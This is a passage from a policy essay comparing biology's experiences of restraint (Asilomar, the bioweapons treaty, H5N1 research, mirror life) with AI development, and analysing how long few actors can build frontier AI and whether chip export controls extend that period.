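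Experiments settled much of the question. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the standard laboratory strain of gut bacterium, inside a maximum-containment building, and exposed mice to the modified bacteria. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. Specialists had already concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain was too weak to cause an epidemic. Unrelated research that year gave further reassurance by showing that many animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria can't easily make working proteins from them. NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions.

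This result supports the learning premise. Researchers learned little from the halt and got much of their answer by making a version of what they feared. But they made it in small amounts, in a sealed building, after several years of preparing the rules and the weakened bacteria. If the 1974 halt had continued until somebody proved the work safe, the proof might never have come.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

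The organisers concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt. The historian Susan Wright and other critics later argued that biologists had protected their right to govern themselves by treating the danger as a technical problem of containment.

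Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory, got a say only because their city council stopped the riskier experiments for several months, starting in the summer of 1976. A review board of ordinary citizens then recommended allowing the work under slightly stricter rules than NIH's.

Berg told critics that the meeting had little time, and that weapons and human genetic engineering were too remote and speculative to discuss in 1975. The Cambridge board's experience partly supports him, because citizens who studied the question for months reached conclusions similar to the scientists'. The omission of weapons looks worse, because the Soviet Union had by then begun a secret programme to make weapons with the new genetics.

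Commercial interest in the technique also followed soon after the meeting. Berg and colleagues reported no practical application of it in 1975, although they expected important ones. Fourteen months after the conference, Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of genetic engineering. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They had to destroy the material and start again. In 2008, Berg wrote that most of the scientists of 1975 worked in public institutions and could speak without worrying about an employer's business. He thought this would be much harder to repeat now that so many scientists work for companies.

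### A ban that came before genetic engineering

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for any other country. His advisers thought such weapons were unreliable in battle and added little for a country with nuclear bombs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that if the United States perfected them, it would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. So the small number of countries able to build good biological weapons became a reason for the leading one not to build them.

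The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, months before Berg's laboratory published the first artificial joining of DNA from different sources. It came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins, whatever their origin, except in types and quantities that have a peaceful purpose. Because the negotiators defined the ban by purpose instead of listing particular germs, it covered genetic engineering without needing an amendment.

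The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders signed the convention and then greatly enlarged their own programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had helped persuade them that genetics could produce new kinds of weapon, and in the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, and many believed that the Americans were cheating too. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for more than a decade about whether to believe it. They had no detailed account of Biopreparat until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director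 of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Countries agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention easily, partly because it required so little of them. The United States gave up weapons its generals did not much want, and no country had to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. Inspectors might not have detected the Soviet Union's secret weapons program anyway, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. Talks on adding inspections took up much of the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

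The convention did establish a norm against biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined, and no government now openly claims a right to them. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme and lie about its accidents, and it could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. But during the treaty's first two decades, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI developers that agreed on a norm without inspections would run the same risk of secret violations, as Gan's model of a pause suggests.

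### Making a virus spread in order to prepare for it

A dispute about bird flu is the closest match in biology to the argument for early development. By 2011, H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each reported making a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza affects much as it affects people.

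Supporters of the experiments argued that nature might produce such a virus anyway, so a few careful laboratories should study it first. If health agencies knew which genetic changes were dangerous, they could look for them in samples from birds and start preparing vaccines early. This is a form of the argument that someone will build a dangerous capability anyway. Here the head start is more secure, because evolution does not speed up in response to a laboratory's progress, as a rival company might. Opponents replied that a leak could start the pandemic the work was meant to prevent, and that published methods would let less careful people repeat it.

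In December 2011, an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. The next month, leading influenza researchers voluntarily paused the work for 60 days, a pause that eventually lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full by the summer. After that, how many laboratories could attempt the work depended mainly on skill and equipment.

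The benefits of the 2011 experiments are real but hard to measure. Health agencies added the genetic changes to the lists they use to judge how threatening a new strain is. In 2014, a group of influenza specialists argued that data from such experiments had also helped them choose which strains to prepare vaccines against. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other critics answered that a change can have different effects in different strains, and that most countries collect too few samples for the lists to give much warning. H5N1 spread in American dairy cattle for several months before anyone identified it there in March 2024. Laboratories could then compare samples with the lists, but more testing on farms would have given a much earlier warning. Nobody has pointed to an outbreak that the 2011 experiments prevented or shortened.

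### Pausing the money, then banning it

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a review of individual proposals. The department reviewed only a handful of projects, and some of the H5N1 influenza work resumed. The government had created a review procedure, but scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk.

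A stricter review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The White House missed the deadline. According to Reason (2025), Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay.

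In July 2026, the U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It forbids federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a germ spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or reviving an extinct one. A single independent board will review borderline projects. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover most privately funded work, which would take further legislation to regulate. It also generally doesn't restrict computer-only research, even when that work involves designing new biological agents. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules.

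Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules were based on a limited list of germs, while the new ones depend on what the research might lead to. The new rules cover germs that nobody has thought to list, but scientists must predict the very results their experiments are meant to discover. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter control, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which carries his comment, says that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. The projects remain suspended for now.

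The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the money should go into safer buildings and better training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Those measures would lower the risk of a leak but would not stop others from copying the published results.

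### Stopping ten years early

The new American policy also bans funding for organisms that nobody can make yet, including mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. It might grow quite normally, but immune systems and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria might fail to recognise it, because they identify their targets largely by shape.

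Some biologists saw mirror cells as a fascinating goal. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave teams at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, nearly $4 million in all to work towards them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that nobody should make them. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of its members had at first been sceptical of the risks, and for some, creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal. Kate Adamala had herself worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

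The group rejected the compromise of building a mirror bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory, because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories and anyone with such a bacterium could fairly easily engineer one without the safeguards. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The benefits of building mirror bacteria were also small. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

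The warning about mirror bacteria came before even a few actors could build them. Two of the people who wrote it estimated in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the United Nations' scientific advisers, who expect progress to lower the cost, "increasing the range of actors who might attempt" it. Advocates of early development start from the same forecast, but the UN advisers concluded that governments should agree on red lines well before anyone can cross them.

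### Where to draw the line

Biologists have since argued at length about where to draw the red line. Adamala and colleagues wanted to stop people from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but proposed no new limits on the use of mirror molecules in drugs and basic research. Experts at a British government roundtable in January 2025 took a similar view, fearing that a ban on everything called mirror life would end useful work on components (UK government, 2025). Some scientists would draw the line earlier, at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). A mirror ribosome could be a valuable tool for making drugs, so drawing the line there would give up more benefits than banning only the finished organism.

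The discussion has been unusually international. Scientists met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* has four chairs, including the presidents of the European Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. The most detailed advice to a government comes from *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that the United States work with China first, and promise never to make mirror life even if it suspects another country of trying. It favors openness because secrecy would create the kind of suspicion Soviet scientists had of the Americans. It also warns against waiting to adapt, since containment might become impossible with the first successful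 experiment.

So far the restraint seems to be holding. According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, the scientists who issued the 2024 warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. But they were asking researchers to give up little, since the field had a few million dollars of known funding and no product that depended on the organism. Kalra and colleagues expect some scientists may go ahead regardless, because they doubt the danger or think they can control it.

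The warning about mirror life might also be mistaken. Many people feared recombinant DNA in 1974, and experiments showed that their fears were exaggerated. Researchers can't run the equivalent experiment on mirror life without making the organism, but they can test how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules and work on ways to detect mirror life. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported progress on detection in November. Holding off will have lost some years of research if the fears prove exaggerated, but if they prove correct and somebody has already made the organism, there may be no way to recall it.

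### When being few was a reason to wait

| | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | H5N1 experiments | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it at the start? | A handful of laboratories, soon many | A few states | A few specialised laboratories | Nobody |
| Could people undo the harm? | Unclear in 1974 | Not after a large attack | Not once a pandemic had begun | Probably never |
| Did study require creating the danger? | To a large extent | Seldom, for defence | For some questions | Not for defence |
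| Commercial pressure | Slight in 1974, strong by 1977 | Very little | Little | Little so far |
| What happened? | A short halt, then rules that loosened | A ban, and a huge secret violation | Full publication, later a funding pause and ban | A halt before the capability existed |

Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four cases in which going ahead early was clearly beneficial. Researchers had no good substitute for the experiments, and they could begin with ones whose failure would probably do little harm. They did not know in advance that the harm would be reversible, but they made this more likely by using a weak bacterium and a sealed building, and they postponed experiments where neither seemed enough. There is no such first step with mirror bacteria, because even the weakest version would give others most of what they needed to make a strong one. The risk of irreversible harm is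 therefore a reason to hold back, as it is in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adopting a new technology.

The H5N1 experiments fall in between. They answered some questions that surveillance alone could not, but their benefit depended on sampling and vaccine production that almost no one had funded. Early knowledge of a danger is less useful when no one is ready to act on it, and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 exposed much the same weakness.

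Military fear and secrecy were enough to drive the Soviet biological weapons programme, the worst violation, with almost no commercial pressure. Where commercial pressure did matter, it took effect quickly. Biologists agreed to their halt about two years before the race for insulin, and they probably couldn't have done so during it. The leading AI companies are already selling the systems they would have to stop improving, so their position is closer to that of the insulin researchers in 1977 than to that of Berg and his colleagues in 1974.

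The four cases also differ in what a rival gains by going first. A country that secretly made better biological weapons could hope to use them, and a company that copied the insulin gene first could hope to sell insulin. A country that made mirror bacteria would endanger its own people along with everyone else's, so it would give up little by promising not to make them, even if others cheat. Many AI developers and governments expect the first powerful systems to bring their owners great wealth or military strength. As long as they do, they will find it harder to hold back than the mirror-life researchers did, even if the danger to everyone is just as great.

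## How long does the few-actor period last, and can export controls extend it?

Recombinant DNA techniques spread quickly because a good laboratory already had nearly everything it needed. By contrast, the strongest AI models require many thousands of advanced chips, so only a handful of companies can build them at first. The few-actor period ends when other actors can build them with fewer chips or obtain more chips.

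### Two effects of cheaper computing

Every year, chips deliver more computing power per dollar and researchers find methods that need less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these improvements. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect raises the performance that a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders move further ahead.

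In their model, a system's performance *p* depends on the money invested in training it, *i*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Here *f*ₕ converts money into computing power, and *f*ₐ converts computing power into performance. Both conversions improve with time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders will usually be the first to build a dangerous capability. Companies with moderate budgets follow, and eventually individuals, but by then the biggest spenders have much stronger capabilities.

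*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This excludes the cost of training. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical case in which each attempt to break into a well-defended company uses $1 million of computing when AI first becomes able to do it.

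| Years later | Cost of the same attempt | What $1 million of computing would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1 million |
| 1 | $77,000 | $13 million |
| 2 | $5,900 | $169 million |
| 3 | $455 | $2.2 billion |

The second column shows the access effect and the third shows the performance effect. If one actor has *R* times as much money as another, the poorer one must wait ln *R* ÷ ln 13 years longer to afford the attack. The extra wait is about 11 months for an actor with a tenth of the money and 22 months for one with a hundredth.

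The rate at which costs fall is uncertain and changes over time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls about 75-fold a year when a capability is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, the actor with a hundredth of the money waits 16 months instead of 22. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. One reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that AI companies lose money on some sales, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Another noted that finished work costs more than a benchmark answer because somebody has to check it. This extra cost is less reassuring about crime, since an attacker can tolerate most attempts failing.

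The few-actor period depends on who can build a capability, so the computing power needed to train a model matters more than the computing power needed to run it. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. These figures may be too high, because the post leaves out some proprietary models whose training outsiders cannot measure. At the lower rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's model after about 20 months.

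### Does the period get shorter if the leader waits?

In this simple model, the few-actor period lasts 20 months whether the leader builds the capability this year or next, so it is no shorter if AI arrives later because it is hard to build. It may even be longer, because the biggest developers are increasing their budgets quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. If a smaller developer's computing power stayed the same while the leader's quadrupled each year, the gap between them would grow by six months every year.

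The period does get shorter if the leader could build the capability but waits while others keep working, because each month of waiting removes a month of the lead. A pause that covers everyone has a similar effect if methods keep improving during it. After 20 months at the 16-fold rate, anyone with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could build the capability as soon as the pause ended. So the premise that the number of actors grows with time is true of a capability that somebody is holding back, but a capability nobody can build yet won't necessarily have more builders if it arrives later.

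The performance effect also protects people only if a stronger model can defend against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work for some cyberattacks. It may fail in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. It also fails when an ordinary model is already good enough to exploit well-known weaknesses, as in the attacks of autumn 2026, because a better model then gives its owner little extra advantage.

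### How far behind are the followers?

The measured gaps are shorter than the budgets suggest. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine tests of hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, looked only at hacking skills, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days it took open-weight models to match proprietary models' earlier scores.

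| Follower | What the tests covered | Time behind leading closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | 93 days | Raschka |
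| Amazon Ergo | General benchmarks | 177 days | Raschka |

All the followers named here have open weights, and all except Ergo are Chinese, so the table gives a rough answer for both Chinese developers and open-weight models. The two answers may soon differ, because some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private, according to Anthropic.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be narrowing. AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though part of a follower's speed comes from copying the leader, which cannot put it ahead.

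News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in scores at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that it was about 3 percent by October. Readers can't convert these percentages into months, and the percentages shrink automatically once the leaders approach the maximum score.

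In CAISI's results, the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 on a mathematics competition, 32 to 71 on difficult hacking problems, and 44 to 78 on an unpublished programming test. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging the gap by any fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was written.

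After a lag of 3 to 8 months, a handful of Chinese companies can build such models too, so still only a few actors can build them. But once a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model and remove its safeguards, which ends the adaptation buffer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

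### What the measurements miss

A steady lag in the past doesn't show how quickly followers will match a sudden advance. AISI says its estimate does not predict when open models will match the large jump it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Three months after that jump, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap between Kimi K3 and the best models. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

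The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there may not carry over to a well-guarded company. The table has no figures for help with biological weapons, control of hundreds of cooperating agents, or the ability to automate AI research, which matters most for takeoff.

Companies also keep some models private, so a follower that trails the best public model by four months may trail the best private one by much more. Computing capacity matters too, because a developer that can run many more copies of its model is more powerful than a rival with an equally good one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the American data centre Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

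These measurements all cover the lead, not the catch-up time, which was twice as long in Gan's example. Chinese developers might therefore need longer than the table suggests to catch up with a leader that stopped advancing.

### Why chip controls take effect late

The United States and its allies make the best AI chips and the machines that manufacture them. If they refuse to sell these to a country, developers there can build fewer and weaker models, and the few-actor period lasts longer. These export controls take years to have their full effect.

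Chips delivered before an export ban keep working after it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the American government had banned their sale to China. Companies can also smuggle chips or rent computing power in a third country. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because American law controlled the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

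All three sources become less adequate as the frontier moves. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the computing needed for a leading model grew at that rate, a developer that had exactly enough chips today and could get no more would have 38 percent of what it needed after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three. The chips that went through Malaysia were worth less than a third of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That many smuggled chips could still train a strong model, but they could not keep a country's whole industry at the frontier.

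A chip control is weak at first and stronger after some years, but it weakens again if the target learns to make its own chips.

### Four years of changing rules

The American rules have not had a steady aim for long enough to test this pattern cleanly.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment |
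| October 2023 | Banned the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need, and more equipment |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, halting sales |
| May 2025 | Dropped a planned rule that would have limited chip sales to most other countries |
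| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of the much stronger H200, in return for 25 percent |
| January 2026 | Began to judge H200 applications case by case, with a cap on volume and a ban on military use |

For the first year of the export controls, Chinese companies could buy a chip almost as good as the banned one, and some stocked up. The 2023 rule ended those sales but still allowed the H20, which was useful for running models because it had fast memory. By the American government's measure of processing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20.

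Allowing H200 sales to China changed the purpose of the policy. The 2022 rules were meant to hold China below a fixed level, whereas selling it a chip that American customers first received about two years earlier keeps it a certain distance behind. Supporters of the change hoped it would also keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. But the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and its customs officers blocked the H200 in January 2026 before officials approved some purchases.

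The House of Representatives voted that month to extend the controls to rented computing. In May, Anthropic was still asking the government to close that gap, to spend more on catching smugglers, and to restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines already in China.

### Have the controls held Chinese developers back?

The controls have clearly reduced China's supply of chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's total output of computing power will be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Leading Chinese developers also say the shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". These statements are some evidence, but executives who want the controls lifted have a reason to complain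 about them. Chinese officials who dismiss the controls as futile may also hope to persuade Washington to drop them.

The effect of export controls on models is harder to find. The gap in capabilities narrowed in the years when the gap in chips was supposed to be widening. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented computing, distillation and the skill of Chinese researchers. If so, the controls as enforced have extended the few-actor period by less than one would expect from chip production figures. But nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. They might have caught up years ago, in which case a lag of several months is a success.

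Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared them. Bloomberg Intelligence sees a general difference in approach, in which American companies use plentiful chips to maximize performance and Chinese companies accept slightly lower performance at a much lower cost. Anthropic argues that better methods make computing power more productive but don't replace it, since researchers need many chips to find those methods. These points can both be true, because a shortage gives a company more reason to look for efficient methods but leaves it fewer chips to test them on.

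### The case that controls speed up self-sufficiency

The best argument against chip controls is that they help build the Chinese chip industry that will make them ineffective. When Chinese AI companies could buy from Nvidia, most had no reason to use Huawei's weaker chips and immature software. A ban turned them into Huawei's customers. Their money pays for the next generation of chips, and their engineers find and fix the faults. Once they have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they may not return to Nvidia even if the ban ends.

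There are signs that China is getting better at making advanced chips. In August 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than many American officials had thought possible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips, and hoped to make working chips with it between 2028 and 2030. If they succeed, China could also sell AI chips to countries that America now refuses to supply. The controls would then have extended the few-actor period in the 2020s but increased the number of actors in the 2030s.

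Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and has long supported the controls, finds little evidence for this. China started its large chip subsidies years before October 2022, so it would have sought independence anyway. China still cannot make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. The cloud executive who called the effect of American chips huge also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own efforts.

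The disagreement depends largely on what limits Chinese production. A ban on Nvidia's chips helps Huawei if it lacks customers, but extra customers won't raise its output if it lacks machines and memory. Judging by the production figures, machines and memory seem to be the main limit at present. Beijing has also been reluctant to let companies buy American chips, so it would probably protect Huawei's market whatever Washington did. This makes controls on equipment easier to defend than controls on chips, though equipment is also where China has the most reason to develop substitutes. Chinese chips will probably do little to weaken the controls before 2028. After that the effect could be large, and forecasts are much less reliable.

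### A lead of 12 to 24 months

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic claimed that if the United States and its allies acted now against both evasion of chip export controls and distillation, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. China would then not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic published no calculation for this range, but it cited an estimate that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

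A version of the earlier formula gives a rough check. The follower reaches the leader's old level when growth in its chip stock and better methods together make up for the factor of 11. The first column of the next table shows how much the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls each year. The 3-fold figure is the estimate of progress in algorithms from *The Price of Progress*, and the higher figures come from the LessWrong post.

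| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Lead if Chinese computing power grows 2.6-fold a year | Lead if it does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14 months | 26 months |
| 16-fold | 8 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 7 months |

Anthropic's range is plausible only if followers improve their methods slowly. At the higher rates of improvement, even an 11-fold advantage in chips gives a lead of less than a year, only slightly longer than the lead CAISI measured in May. Part of those higher rates may come from copying stronger models, so stopping distillation could move China from the lower rows of the table towards the top row. The calculation therefore supports Anthropic's view that chip controls need to be combined with limits on access to models. It leaves out the possibility that the leader will use its AI to speed up its own research, which could make the lead longer than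 any figure in the table.

If Amodei was right in September that a dangerous swarm of agents might be only 6 to 12 months away, export controls that officials tighten today will also hardly have begun to work by then.

### Restricting access to models

Rules about access to models take effect much sooner than chip controls, which restrict what a rival can build two years later. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from Anthropic's two newest models. An order like this restricts what people can use the same week. It also makes distillation harder and stops foreign developers from using the models in their own research.

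The order came within weeks of Project Glasswing's expansion abroad. Unless officials make exceptions, a rule based on nationality shuts out a hospital's security team in an allied country as well as a Chinese laboratory. Foreign defenders who lose access to the best closed models lose their time to prepare for the attacks they will face when an open model matches their capabilities a few months later.

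Such an order does not stop a rival from building its own model. It can cover only companies that the government controls, and it becomes pointless once somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. It can make use of a lead of several months but can do little to extend it to several years.

### What a longer lead is for

If the policies work and American companies are 18 months ahead in 2028, a developer could study its newest model for the 16 months that matter most in Bostrom's tables and still be ahead. Anthropic warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate.

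An 18-month lead would also allow American companies to press on, and might tempt them to. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead keeps growing, American AI deters aggression, and the world runs on American models. In May, Anthropic recommended closing the loopholes, stopping distillation and exporting more American AI. It did not recommend using any of the lead to slow down, though Amodei proposed pacing four months later.

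A developer can also use its lead only once. Chip controls work largely because the frontier keeps moving beyond what a rival's chips can do. If the leader stops, the rival has a fixed target that takes fewer chips to reach every year. In the table, a leader with 11 times its rival's computing power would have between 6 and 26 months before the rival caught up, and no more time after that unless the two had reached an agreement.

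A lead over China doesn't give any American company a lead over the others. Several of them are within months of each other, and each can still fear being overtaken if it pauses. But one government can regulate all of them, which is much easier than negotiating with China. The most useful thing export controls can do for safety may be to let a national law slow frontier AI development for longer before a foreign rival makes the law pointless.

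Anthropic also expects China to engage most productively on safety when America has a large advantage. Gan's model gives this some support, but the American nuclear monopoly is evidence against it. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, a country under tightening chip controls may regard a proposed pause as an attempt to keep it behind, and may ask for an end to the controls in return for agreeing. The United States could offer to end them only if it had not already sold the chips.

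Whether the lead is growing or shrinking matters as much as its length. If Huawei's share of computing power does halve between 2026 and 2027, and officials close the loopholes, America's position will be stronger in 2028 than it is now. In that case, fear of China is a reason to wait for the controls to work before building the most dangerous systems. A leader that expected Chinese chips to catch up within a year or so would instead have reason to hurry, but few of the people calling for speed in 2026 predict that.

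## Does acting early bring in more actors?

Export controls can slow rivals down, but a developer that builds a dangerous capability early may speed them up by showing that it is possible, attracting money to the field, giving competitors something to copy, and creating files worth stealing. This would shorten the period when only a few actors can build the capability, which was the reason for acting early.

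How much of this happens differs between development, limited release and general release.

| What brings rivals in | Development | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Only if word gets out | Usually, because users talk | Yes |
| Revenue and investment | Only if investors hear of it | To some extent | Yes, most strongly |
| Distillation | No | If a user copies answers or resells access | Yes |
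| Published methods | If the developer publishes them | If the developer publishes them | If the developer publishes them |
| Theft of models or secrets | Yes | Yes, with more people to steal from | Yes, but little more than before |

Of the ways early development can bring in more actors, theft is the hardest to avoid, because a developer can keep quiet about a system and still have it stolen. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Someone who stole a finished model's weights could run it at once, without having to develop their own. A developer that hurries also has to protect the system sooner, with whatever security it has by then.

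### What rivals learned from GPT-3

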